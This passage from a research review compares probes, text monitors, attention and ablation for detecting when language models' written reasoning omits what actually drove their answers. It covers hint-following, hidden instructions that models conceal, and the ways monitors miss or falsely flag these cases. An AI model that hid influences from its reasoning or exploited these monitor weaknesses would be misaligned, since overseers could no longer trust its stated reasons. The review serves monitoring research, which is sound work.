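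### Detecting a hint from a single run

A probe would be much more useful to an auditor if it worked without the ablation. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) built such probes for Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions and three kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, a metadata tag, and an earlier reply in which the model appeared to have already given the answer. They hinted at every option in turn and also asked each question without a hint.

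The hard cases are those where the model gives the hinted answer, because it might have chosen that answer anyway. The run without the hint shows whether it switched, but the detectors don't have access to that run. One probe read the activations just before the reasoning began, and another read them at the end. The text monitor, GPT-5-nano, received the prompt, the reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint. It then scored how likely the model was to have answered differently without the hint.

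The early probe did about as well as the monitor, although the model had not yet written any reasoning. The late probe did better than the monitor for all three models, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. In one case, a metadata tag made Qwen change its answer to a science question from A to B. Its reasoning supported B without mentioning the tag. The monitor judged that the tag had not caused the answer, but the probe's score of 0.954 out of 1 indicated that it had.

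An early warning system would also have to distinguish these switches from cases where the model will not follow the hint. The early probe's AUROC on that task was between 0.65 and 0.82. This is well above guessing, but the probe would still produce many false alarms.

The comparison favours the probes in several ways. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate probe for each combination of model, question set and hint, using labels from up to 3,200 questions. The text monitor was a small model that got no examples. For the expert and metadata hints, the researchers also left out every response whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". This helps show what a probe adds to a simple word search, but it removes the cases that are easiest for a text monitor, so the results can't show which detector is better overall.

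The probes may have learned to detect something other than the hint's influence, such as whether the answer is right. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right without a hint and is equally likely to switch to any option that the hint suggests. Then 70% of the answers it would have given anyway are right, but only 10% of the answers it switches to are. A detector based only on whether each answer was right would have an AUROC of 0.80, even though it used no information about the hint's effect. The researchers don't establish which features their probes rely on. Testing the probes separately on right and wrong answers would help settle this.

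Detecting the hint can't explain the results, because every prompt in the main comparison contained a hint that matched the answer. This control is important because the hint was easy to detect. Other probes could use activations from the end of the reasoning to identify which option the hint pointed to with more than 86% accuracy for Qwen and Gemma, even when the model had not followed the hint.

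### Giving both detectors the same labels

The fairest comparison comes from Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* They trained a probe and a text monitor on the same labels and tested both on school mathematics and common-sense questions. They audited a small model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which they had fine-tuned to follow hints at a range of rates. Each hint was a user's suggestion of the correct answer. An answer counted as relying on the hint if the model gave it with the hint but gave a different one without it.

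The researchers also tested a version of the model that answers directly, and two versions (CODI and SIM-CoT) that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. For these three, the text monitor saw only the question, with its hint, and the answer. The average AUROCs, to within about 0.01, were:

| How the model reasons | Mathematics: text monitor / probe | Common sense: text monitor / probe |
|---|---|---|
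| In words | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.81 |
| Not at all | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.94 |
| In numbers (CODI) | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.91 |
| In numbers (SIM-CoT) | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.79 / 0.78 |

When the model reasoned in words, the two detectors performed almost equally well on mathematics, but the probe did much better on common sense. The difference seems to depend on whether following the hint leaves a visible contradiction. In mathematics, the answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79% of the cases that relied on the hint, compared with 4% of the others. In one response, the model calculated 80 but answered 60.

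Common-sense reasoning is more flexible, so the model could usually find an argument for the hinted option. The reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in only 26% of the cases that relied on the hint, compared with 7% of the others. To test this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the cases that relied on the hint with text from unrelated questions. This artificial mismatch raised the text monitor's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.82.

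Part of the main probe's strength came from reading activations at the answer, where its verdicts depended mostly on the token that stated the answer. The researchers also tested both detectors on the reasoning alone, giving the text monitor a rough translation into words when the model reasoned in numbers. On mathematics, the text monitor usually did better than the probe when the model reasoned in words, and the probe usually did better when the model reasoned in numbers. On common sense, the probe had some advantage.

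Giving the text monitor this translation along with the question and answer raised its AUROC on mathematics to about 0.89, close to the probe's. On common-sense questions, the translation was mostly unreadable and didn't help. Probes may therefore matter more if future models do more of their reasoning outside the text, although the SIM-CoT result shows that they won't always do better.

In the second row of the table, a text monitor that saw no reasoning still reached 0.87 on mathematics, probably by estimating how hard the questions were. After the strongest fine-tuning, the models gave the hinted answer more than nine times in ten, so whether an answer relied on the hint depended almost entirely on whether the model could have solved the question alone. Both detectors could learn to estimate that without detecting the hint's influence. The comparison between them is fair, but the scores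 may not carry over to models that follow hints only occasionally.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, also gave the same 100 labelled examples to a simple probe, GPT-4.1 and some of the human readers, but for a different task. They sent harmful requests to reasoning models and asked each detector to predict from the reasoning whether the final response would be safe.

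On 60 test cases, the probe did best. The people who studied the examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up misleading cues such as the length of the reasoning. In one case, a model wrote that the task was illegal and it should not help, then gave the instructions anyway.

On larger test sets, the researchers compared the probe with GPT-4.1-nano, which got no examples, and ModernBERT, a text classifier they trained on labelled reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the probe had an F1 score of 69.1 out of 100, compared with 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano and 43.6 for ModernBERT. On another set, the probe led ModernBERT by less, 73.7 to 65.0.

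F1 depends on a detector's threshold, and training helps a probe set it well. The results were less consistent when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. On this measure, the best text classifier beat the probe for two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, scoring 61.1 to the probe's 54.2 for one and 53.2 to 52.7 for the other.

This study is good evidence that activations can reveal what a model is about to do when its text is ambiguous. It is only indirect evidence that they can reveal reasons the model left out of its text, because Chan and colleagues were predicting the safety of a response that an auditor could read. Their probe would be most useful for stopping a model before it finishes an unsafe response.

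### Would better reading be enough?

If text monitors fail only because they are weak, a stronger monitor would be simpler than a probe and would also work on models whose activations the auditor can't access. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested how much improving the text monitor could help, using seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

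The researchers planted the same irrelevant detail in two ways. In the implicit version, a user choosing between two flights might mention in passing that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. In the explicit version, the user told the model to act on that detail and hide that it had done so. For the cases where the model's behaviour changed, the researchers told a monitor based on GPT-5 exactly which detail to look for and had it judge whether the reasoning revealed the detail's influence.

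Three of the four kinds of task were everyday choices between two options, very hard multiple-choice questions, and requests for Python code that left the choice of software library to the model. In the multiple-choice questions, the implicit influence was a pattern in the worked examples, whose correct answers were all in the same position. On these three kinds of task, the researchers repeated the test with four more monitors, two using other leading models and two using GPT-5 with different instructions. They counted a case as caught if any of the five monitors caught it.

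| Task | Implicit: GPT-5 alone / any of five | Explicit: GPT-5 alone / any of five |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 16% / 27% | 62% / 88% |
| Hard multiple choice | 19% / 21% | 60% / 62% |
| Coding | 93% / 95% | 94% / 96% |

On the first two tasks, five monitors pooled together still missed most of the implicit influences. The monitors tended to miss the same cases, which suggests that the clues were not in the text. On coding, reading the text was almost always enough to detect the influence. The fourth task, rating things such as essays and job applicants, fell in between: GPT-5 detected 57% of implicit influences and 68% of explicit ones.

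A human annotator did little better than the main monitor. The annotator read 80 cases the monitor had missed, drawn from all four tasks and both versions, without knowing the monitor's verdicts, and saw signs of the influence in four.

The monitor detected explicit influences more often than implicit ones, but it also raised many more false alarms. On everyday choices, when the influence had not changed the model's choice, GPT-5 still wrongly reported one in about 3% of implicit cases and 39% of explicit cases. Models often discussed the secret instruction even when they did not follow it. Duzan and Stickland don't report false alarms for the pooled monitors. For the three Claude models, the monitors could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have omitted some of the clues.

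Instructing the models in a system prompt to focus on practical factors such as price and timing made the omissions worse. Detection on everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, while the irrelevant details changed almost as many choices as before. A developer who added this instruction to reduce bias might see less evidence of bias in the reasoning and wrongly conclude that it had worked.

Detection improved when the model had to connect several facts to use the detail. The researchers replaced the remark about an airline with a chain of at least six facts scattered through the prompt. For instance, the facts might link the airline to its owner, the owner to a contractor, and the contractor to a fine for withholding pay. On everyday choices, detection rose from 12% to 51% for the details that they could rewrite this way. For Claude Opus 4.5, it rose from 6% to 76%. But Opus needed a chain of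 15 facts before it had to reason in writing, so stronger models may be able to use more complicated influences without writing down their reasoning.

A task can require written reasoning without the reasoning revealing every influence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* shows this with thyroid diagnoses by Qwen3-8B. The model had to choose among ten conditions, and the analysis covered only cases in which it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without reasoning. The researchers removed one patient attribute at a time and sampled at least 1,000 responses with and without it. The minimum share of correct answers that an attribute influenced is

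R = (accuracy with the attribute − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the attribute

If the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the prompt and 40% of the time without it, R is 0.10/0.50, or 20%. At least a fifth of the correct answers must then have depended on the patient's sex, because the model could get at most four fifths of them right without it.

The actual averages were at least 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a clinical attribute called "query on thyroxine". The reasoning almost never presented either as an influence. A language model judged this, and its labels matched human labels in 93–95% of a sample.

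The attributes also seem to have influenced the answer mostly through the reasoning, even though the text didn't acknowledge them. The researchers took reasoning that the model had written without the attribute and added the attribute to the prompt only once the answer had settled. This produced 7% of the usual effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine attribute, so most of the effect depended on the attribute being present while the model was reasoning. The attributes may have slightly changed many steps that were mainly about something else.

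A better text monitor could still find some of what these monitors missed. Neither study trained a monitor on labelled examples of silent influence. Such a monitor might learn, for example, that certain practical arguments appear more often when an irrelevant detail has shifted the choice. Together, the studies are strong evidence that written reasoning can leave out influences that ordinary readers can't recover. They don't show that activations would reveal those influences, because neither study tested a probe.

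Testing a probe on the thyroid diagnoses would be difficult. The ablation shows that the patient's sex affected at least 19% of the correct answers, but not which ones. Without reliable labels for individual responses, researchers couldn't train a probe in the usual way or count its false alarms.

### How fair the comparisons are

None of these six studies tests attention weights against a text monitor. Forced answers have had one favourable comparison, in the TRACE experiments on planted loopholes, where neither TRACE nor the text monitor learned from labelled cases. For probes, the evidence is as follows:

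| Study | What it compared | Was it fair? | Replacing text or adding to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfati and colleagues | A correctness probe with a measure of word similarity, after removing or adding articles | No. There was no text monitor, the two correlations cover different cases, and the main results include no false-alarm rate | Adding, but the ablation had already found the influence |
| Mirtaheri and Belkin | Trained probes with GPT-5-nano on hinted questions | Partly. Only the probes had labelled examples, and the test left out many cases that mentioned the hint | Mostly adding, because for two of the three hints the cases were ones a word search would miss |
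| Ferreira and colleagues | A probe with a text monitor trained on the same labels | Yes, but on one small model that the researchers had trained to follow hints | Replacing |
| Chan and colleagues | A probe with language models, text classifiers and people | Fairly, where the detectors had the same examples | Replacing, for predicting unsafe responses |
| Duzan and Stickland | Five text monitors on implicit and explicit influences | Mostly, but false alarms differed between the two versions | Neither, because there was no probe |
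| *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* | The measured influence of an attribute with how often the reasoning acknowledged it | Yes for groups of responses, but not for individual ones | Neither, because there was no probe |

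## How are the signals combined, and does combining them help?

Combining signals helps if they make different mistakes. Published tests show some gains, but most are modest, and few of the tests measured unfaithful reasoning.

### Four ways to combine scores

An auditor who has a text monitor's score and a probe's score for the same answer can combine them in four main ways:

1. Flag the answer if either detector fires. Each detector keeps its own threshold, and one alarm is enough.
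2. Add standardised scores. The auditor converts each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above that detector's average, and adds them up.
3. Learn the weights. Logistic regression on labelled cases finds how much each score should count.
4. Score the disagreement. The auditor measures how far the model's internals differ from what its text suggests.

Suppose the text monitor's scores average 20 with a standard deviation of 10, and the probe's average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20. An answer that scores 32 and 0.60 has z-scores of 1.2 and 1.5. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 1.64 gives each detector a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so neither flags the answer. But the z-scores add up to 2.7. If the two detectors are independent, a threshold of about 2.33 gives the sum the same false-alarm rate, so adding the scores flags the answer.

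A simple disagreement score would be the probe's z-score minus the text monitor's, and here that difference is only 0.3. The difference would also be small if both z-scores were high, so an auditor who uses a disagreement score still needs the text monitor's own alarm.

### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose a text monitor catches 60% of unfaithful answers and a probe catches 50%, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent, both miss 20% of unfaithful answers (0.40 × 0.50), so flagging an answer when either one does catches 80%. The false-alarm rate also rises, to 9.75% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). If their errors fully overlap, the monitor already flags every answer the probe flags, so the probe adds nothing.

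In 1,000 decisions of which 20 are unfaithful, the results would be:

| Rule | Caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Text monitor alone | 12 | 49 |
| Probe alone | 10 | 49 |
| Either fires, errors fully overlap | 12 | 49 |
| Either fires, errors independent | 16 | 96 |
| Text monitor alone, loosened to 9.75% false alarms | 14 or 15 | 96 |
| Sum of z-scores, errors independent | 16 | 49 |

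If the text monitor and the probe make independent errors, flagging every answer that either one flags appears to catch four more cases than the monitor alone, but it also raises 47 more false alarms. The auditor could accept the same number of false alarms from the monitor alone by lowering its threshold, so the fair comparison is with a monitor loosened to the same 9.75% false-alarm rate. If the monitor's scores for faithful and unfaithful answers follow bell curves of equal width, the loosened monitor catches about 73% of unfaithful answers, and adding the probe gains one or two cases. If the errors partly overlapped and the combined catch rate fell to 70%, loosening the monitor would be better than adding the probe.

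Under the same assumptions, adding the two detectors' z-scores catches as many cases as flagging whenever either score crosses its threshold, with half the false alarms, because the sum reflects how high each score is.

False alarms also build up when an auditor reads one detector many times. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the rate for a task with *n* independent chances of a false alarm, each with probability *p*:

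false-alarm rate per task = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40.1% over ten readings and 64.2% over twenty. If the readings are not independent, the chance over ten could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. An auditor who checks every step of a long task therefore has to set the threshold based on the false alarm rate for the whole task.

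To set that threshold and be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no more than 5%, an auditor needs at least 59 independent clean cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a signal will work at the chosen threshold. In one of Gao's tests, a probe predicted whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions planted in its data. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions.

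### How much do errors overlap?

Detectors that read the same text tend to miss the same cases. Duzan and Stickland tested five text monitors on hard multiple-choice questions, and each caught between 14% and 20% of the implicit influences. Together the five caught 21%, but they would have caught at least 53% if their errors had been independent.

A text monitor may overlap less with a probe than with another text monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Taking a weighted average of the scores from a probe and a small text classifier blocked substantially more attacks than using either alone, while combining two text classifiers helped only modestly. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers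 chose the weights using the test set, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new attacks.

The most direct test on unfaithful reasoning comes from Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. They used FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of written reasoning that human experts have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. For 144 wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, they compared a text monitor based on GPT-4o-mini, a probe and two ways of combining them:

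| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text monitor | 0.599 |
| Probe | 0.656 |
| Both, with learned weights | 0.666 |
| Both, as an average of z-scores | 0.699 |

The monitor's and probe's scores were almost uncorrelated (0.05), which is when combining them should help most. The average of their z-scores beat the monitor by 0.10 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19) but beat the probe by only 0.04. Learned weights did worse than equal ones, probably because there were too few cases to estimate them well. The result covers only one model's wrong answers, and an AUROC of 0.70 is still far too low to judge individual answers.

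Angdembay and colleagues analyzed wrong answers separately because they account for 69% of the benchmark's unfaithful labels. Using only whether an answer was wrong to predict unfaithfulness gave an AUROC of 0.70 across the whole benchmark. A detector can therefore appear to detect unfaithful reasoning when it is mostly detecting wrong answers.

Adding signals can also make a learned combination worse. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote physics problems with an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. They changed the detail and labelled a problem "sensitive" if the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Several detectors then tried to predict these labels on 135 sets of problems:

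| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Classifier reading the chain of thought | 0.599 |
| Nine measurements that need no activations, with learned weights | 0.705 |
| Entropy of the next token alone | 0.727 |
| Probe alone | 0.760 |
| The nine measurements and the activations | 0.772 |

Adding activations to the nine measurements raised the AUROC by 0.067, but the interval (−0.001 to 0.137) just includes zero. The nine measurements included entropy, yet together they did worse than entropy alone, and the full combination was barely better than the probe alone. At a 10% false-alarm rate, entropy identified 36% of the sensitive problems and the probe only 29%, although the probe had the higher AUROC. Mishra and colleagues recommend comparing any probe, on the same cases, with the plausible alternative that takes the fewest resources.

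Combining attention with activations has also worked on a different task, choosing which tokens of a transcript are most worth examining. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a pair of signals beat the best single signal in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.005 to 0.194 AUROC. Some of these pairs combined an attention signal with an activation signal, and most of the best pairs weighted the two signals equally.

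### Blurring the relevant part of an image

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, combined an input ablation with measures of confidence. The ablation blurs the part of an image that a question is about and measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token move. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is

VSI = D(P(next token | original image, question) ‖ P(next token | blurred image, question))

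*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Matton and colleagues also used to measure the effects of concepts. If a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.90 and "no" 0.10, and blurring lowers "yes" to 0.60, the index is 0.23. If "yes" falls only to 0.88, the index is 0.002. Zhang counts an index below 0.05 as insensitive.

To find the region to blur, a parser first picks out the main noun phrase in the question, such as "spoon" in "Is there a spoon in the image?". An object detector then draws a box around the spoon, and another model narrows the box to the spoon's outline. If the detector finds nothing, the system blurs the whole image. This happened for about 19% of the questions in HallusionBench, which includes many charts, but for under 3% of those in the other two main benchmarks.

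Across six models and these three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of samples had an index below 0.05. To test whether the models detected the blur, Zhang trained probes on their vision encoders, using 83 low-index images for Qwen3-VL-8B. The probes distinguished blurred from clean images with 72–79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the most likely answer token changed for only 2–11% of the images. Zhang concludes that the encoder registers the change but the language model does not pass it on to the answer.

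The contrast is partly built in, because these are images for which Qwen3-VL's output had barely changed. An unchanged answer can also be correct. A blurred spoon may still look like a spoon, so a model that relies on the image should still answer "yes". The probes show that the encoders can detect blur, but not that the blur removed the evidence for the answer.

Zhang then tested how well a low index predicted wrong answers, compared with output confidence (the highest probability the model gives to any next token) and hybrids that added several z-scores with equal weights. Across the 18 pairs of model and benchmark, output confidence alone was best in 10, a hybrid that included the index in 7, and the index alone in 1.

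Three of the seven winning hybrids combined only two versions of the same index, one for a blurred region and one for a blurred whole image. In the other four, the index helped alongside a different kind of signal. The differences also varied widely. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, combining the two versions of the index gave an AUROC of 0.636, compared with 0.544 for output confidence. For LLaVA-NeXT on the same benchmark, the same hybrid reached only 0.640, compared with 0.853 for output confidence.

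Zhang picked each winner from a list that included several hybrids after seeing the results, so some winners may have done well by luck. An auditor has to choose a rule before seeing the results. Learned weights raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03 over equal weights in most pairs, but required labelled cases.

The index did best on science questions from a fourth benchmark, MMStar, with an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on 46 questions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.29, so right answers tended to have a lower index than wrong ones.

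The study tested detection of wrong answers, not of unfaithful text. On two of the three main benchmarks, answers were at most eight tokens long, which left no room for written reasoning. The study therefore supports using the index to find answers that may not depend on the image, but an auditor would still have to compare those answers with the model's stated reasons.

### Detecting disagreement between text and internals

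The simplest disagreement rule flags an answer when the model states high confidence but a probe detects an error. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that 65% of wrong reasoning fell into this group. This rule also finds mistakes, which can be honest. Two methods from 2026 are more elaborate and use labels for faithfulness.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built CIE-Scorer, which works in five steps:

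1. It selects a few informative tokens in each sentence of the reasoning. It first drops tokens the model was nearly certain of. It then replaces each remaining token, regenerates the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the next predictions change.
2. It traces a circuit for these tokens. Circuit tracing approximates the model with simpler features and estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction.
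3. A neural network turns each sentence's circuit into a list of numbers, which represents the internal computation. For the written side, the method averages the model's hidden states over the sentence's tokens.
4. It builds one graph for the internal side and one for the written side. Each sentence is a node, linked to the next sentence and to later ones with similar content.
5. It finds the matching of sentences that makes the two graphs as similar as possible, and uses the remaining distance as the score.

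The distance, called Fused Gromov–Wasserstein, adds up two kinds of difference over the matched sentences:

distance = α × (difference in links)² + (1 − α) × (difference in content)²

Training shrinks this distance for reasoning labelled faithful and pushes it above a set margin for reasoning labelled unfaithful. The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with the expert labels from FaithCoT-Bench, against 11 baselines. These included a language model judge, tests that altered the reasoning, and an earlier circuit method called CRV. The comparison with the judge, as percentages, was:

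| Questions | Judge: accuracy / F1 | CIE-Scorer: accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 52.9 / 59.4 | 69.0 / 60.8 |
| Common misconceptions | 61.1 / 67.3 | 78.0 / 71.5 |
| Algebra | 73.7 / 70.3 | 77.0 / 72.8 |
| Biology | 70.2 / 69.2 | 78.0 / 79.7 |

Shen and colleagues report an accuracy gain of 5.4 points on algebra over the strongest baseline, but their own results give 3.3. Accuracy is a poor measure because most of the reasoning is faithful. Across the whole benchmark, labelling everything faithful would be right about 68% of the time on logic and 77% on algebra, almost exactly CIE-Scorer's accuracy. F1 is more informative because it penalizes that rule for catching no unfaithful reasoning. CIE-Scorer's F1 was 1.4 to 4.2 points above the best baseline on each set. Gains this small could be partly due to chance, especially on biology, where the whole benchmark has only 161 labelled examples.

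It is also unclear whether the disagreement itself is useful. The written side consists of hidden states, so the method compares two summaries of the model's internals, and training shapes the distance between them to fit the labels. Performance fell each time the researchers removed one of several components, but they did not test a classifier trained on one side alone.

The second method is VERITAS, from Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. It uses the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce later. The method has four steps:

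1. It pairs faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question and divides each text into five phases. At every layer and phase, it averages the difference between their hidden states.
2. It finds the words whose directions under the lens best match these differences. These words, such as "provided" and "assess", serve as anchors.
3. For new reasoning, it measures how closely the hidden states align with the anchors. It records where the alignment is strong, which anchors are involved, and how the alignment changes across layers and phases.
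4. Logistic regression turns these measurements into a verdict.

Wang and colleagues tested VERITAS on FaithCoT-Bench and on BonaFide, a set of 1,016 reasoning texts whose answers all follow a misleading hint. In BonaFide, a text counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. The results below are balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful reasoning and its accuracy on unfaithful reasoning. Guessing gives 0.5. "Answer tracing" tracks the probability of the final answer as the reasoning proceeds.

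| Detector | Qwen3-4B: BonaFide / FaithCoT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B: BonaFide / FaithCoT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.43 / 0.52 |
| Answer tracing | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.61 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.62 |
| VERITAS | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.88 / 0.70 |

VERITAS beat the strongest baseline by about nine percentage points for each model, averaged over BonaFide and the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench. The paper's abstract gives a 28.4% gain over the judge, but this doesn't follow from the detailed results, where the average gains are about 17 and 23 points. The researchers also picked the best version of VERITAS for each test after seeing the scores, which favours it.

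Every answer in BonaFide is wrong, so VERITAS can't have succeeded on it just by detecting mistakes. But a careful reader could decide most of the labels from the text, because they depend on whether the text acknowledges the hint. The judges had only seven or eight billion parameters, and one did worse than guessing, so the fact that VERITAS beat them is weak evidence that text monitoring couldn't do better.

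A larger problem is that other models wrote most of the reasoning. The researchers recorded activations from Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B as it read these texts, so the activations can't contain any information about the original decision beyond what was in the question and the text. In most cases, then, VERITAS worked as a text classifier. Its classifier also has no separate measure of what the text expresses, so it doesn't directly score disagreement.

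### An audit of one image-based decision

No published study appears to have combined text, attention, a probe and ablation in one test. The closest is the forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues, which did not measure attention. A hypothetical example can show how the four would work together.

An insurer's vision-language model receives a photograph of a dented car door and a claim form. It recommends rejecting the claim and gives one reason: "Rust along the dent shows that the damage is old." The form also contains a clerk's note that the customer has claimed twice before, which the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. Before taking any measurements, the auditor writes down what each signal should look like if the rust led the model to reject the claim.

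| Signal | Prediction if the rust decided | Result | Access and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | No sign of another influence | No sign | The written reasoning and one run of a second model |
| Attention | High on the rust while the model writes about it | High on the rust | The model's internals. The original run computes the weights, but saving them can take a lot of memory |
| Forced answer before any reasoning | Could be either, since the model may see the rust at once | "Reject" in 28 of 30 runs | A way to cut the reasoning short, and 30 short runs |
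| Probe for reliance on clerks' notes | Low | High | The model's internals and labelled cases with planted notes. Each reading then costs very little |
| Ablation | Fewer rejections without the rust, no change without the note | Below | Permission to rerun the model on edited inputs, and 120 full runs |

The results from the text monitor and attention are both consistent with the stated reason. The forced answers indicate that the model usually settles on rejection early, but not why. Only the probe points to the note, and it could be responding to the note's presence instead of its influence. The auditor therefore edits the photograph so that the rust looks like clean paint, deletes the note, and runs every combination of the original and edited inputs 30 times. The combinations include both edits together because either the rust or the note might be enough to cause rejection, in which case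 removing only one would not change the decision.

| Rust | Note | Rejections, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 27 |
| Painted over | Present | 25 |
| Present | Deleted | 9 |
| Painted over | Deleted | 6 |

Deleting the note lowers the rejection rate by 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 40 to 80. Painting over the rust lowers it by 7 points, with an interval of about −10 to 24. The auditor concludes that the reasoning omits a major influence and that the stated reason had at most a modest effect.

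Adding up the signals could have hidden this. Suppose the z-scores for suspicion were −0.5 for the text monitor, −1.0 for the mismatch between text and attention, 0.5 for the early answer and 1.4 for the probe. They add up to 0.4, but the total for four independent signals would have to reach about 3.3 to raise an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate. The low mismatch score would have cancelled most of the probe's warning. In a single case like this, it is better to use the signals that take little compute to choose which edits to test, and to base the verdict on the ablation.

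The available signals depend on who does the audit. A developer already runs the model, so reading a probe adds almost no computation. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) notes that outside auditors lack this advantage because they would have to run the model themselves to obtain its activations. If a commercial model's parameters are private, these auditors may be limited to text monitoring and ablation.

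Among the more specialised methods, the Visual Sensitivity Index took 0.7 to 1.1 seconds per image for models with about seven billion parameters and 2.3 seconds for one with 32 billion, on high-end graphics processors. It also needs access to the model's output probabilities. CIE-Scorer needs open weights and a set of interpretable features trained for that model. It used about half as much memory as CRV, which ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor for two of the four question sets.

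An audit can save most of its computation by first running the detectors that need little of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports cutting computation 100-fold by running a probe on everything and calling a larger classifier only when the probe's score warranted it. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, adding z-scores flagged 65, of which 16 were unfaithful. Ablating only those 65, at 120 runs each, would take 7,800 runs instead of 120,000. The ablations could rule out many of the 49 false alarms, but they would not catch the four unfaithful decisions that the first stage missed.

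## Do the signals hold up on new tasks and under training?

Most detectors lose accuracy on questions unlike those they were trained on, and some do no better than guessing. A text monitor can fail almost completely if training has made a model's written reasoning uninformative, but some evidence suggests that a probe can still work.

### How a detector learns the wrong thing

A detector learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of examples it is trained on, which may not be unfaithfulness. Suppose 80% of the answers that followed a hint were about chemistry, compared with 20% of the others. A detector that recognised only chemistry would have an AUROC of 0.80 on similar questions, but 0.5 on a set of history questions. If every hint in training came from a professor, a detector might learn the word "professor" and miss answers that followed a hint in a metadata tag.

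The threshold can also fail on new questions. If all scores are higher there, it may flag nearly every answer, even though true cases still score above false ones and the AUROC is unchanged.

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks for testing detectors on new data, chosen so that a text monitor based on GPT-5.2 falls short. Most of their results use a score that depends on the threshold:

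g-mean² = share of true cases caught × share of false cases cleared

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A detector that flags everything scores 0, because it clears no false cases.

The researchers had to remove several shortcuts. In an early version of one task, a hint could point to a wrong answer, and text monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was right. In the final version, the hint always points to the right answer. In another task, longer reasoning was more likely to be near its end, so they matched the true and false cases by length.

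### Nine tasks on new data

Eight of the tasks concern Qwen3-32B and one concerns Gemma 3 27B. Most of the labels come from repeated runs. For the first task, for example, the researchers continued each partial reasoning trace 50 times and kept it for testing only if at least 45 continuations agreed.

| Task | Result on new data |
|---|---|
| Will the model stop reasoning soon? | Probes had AUROCs above 0.90, while text monitors did worse than guessing |
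| Will Gemma use a command that shuts it down? | Two kinds of probe had the best g-mean², but AUROCs were similar for probes and text monitors |
| How confident will the model say it is afterwards? | Every method was near or below chance |
| Did a user's opinion sway the answer? | Probes and text monitors fell to about chance, and word counts lost the least |
| Did a professor's opinion sway the answer? | An attention-pooling probe did best |
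| Is this answer unusual for the model? | Most methods barely beat chance |
| Is this reasoning unusually long for the model? | Text monitors did well, and an attention-pooling probe matched them |
| How undecided is the model partway through? | Every method typically did worse than always predicting the average |
| Which earlier sentences does the model still need? | No method did particularly well |

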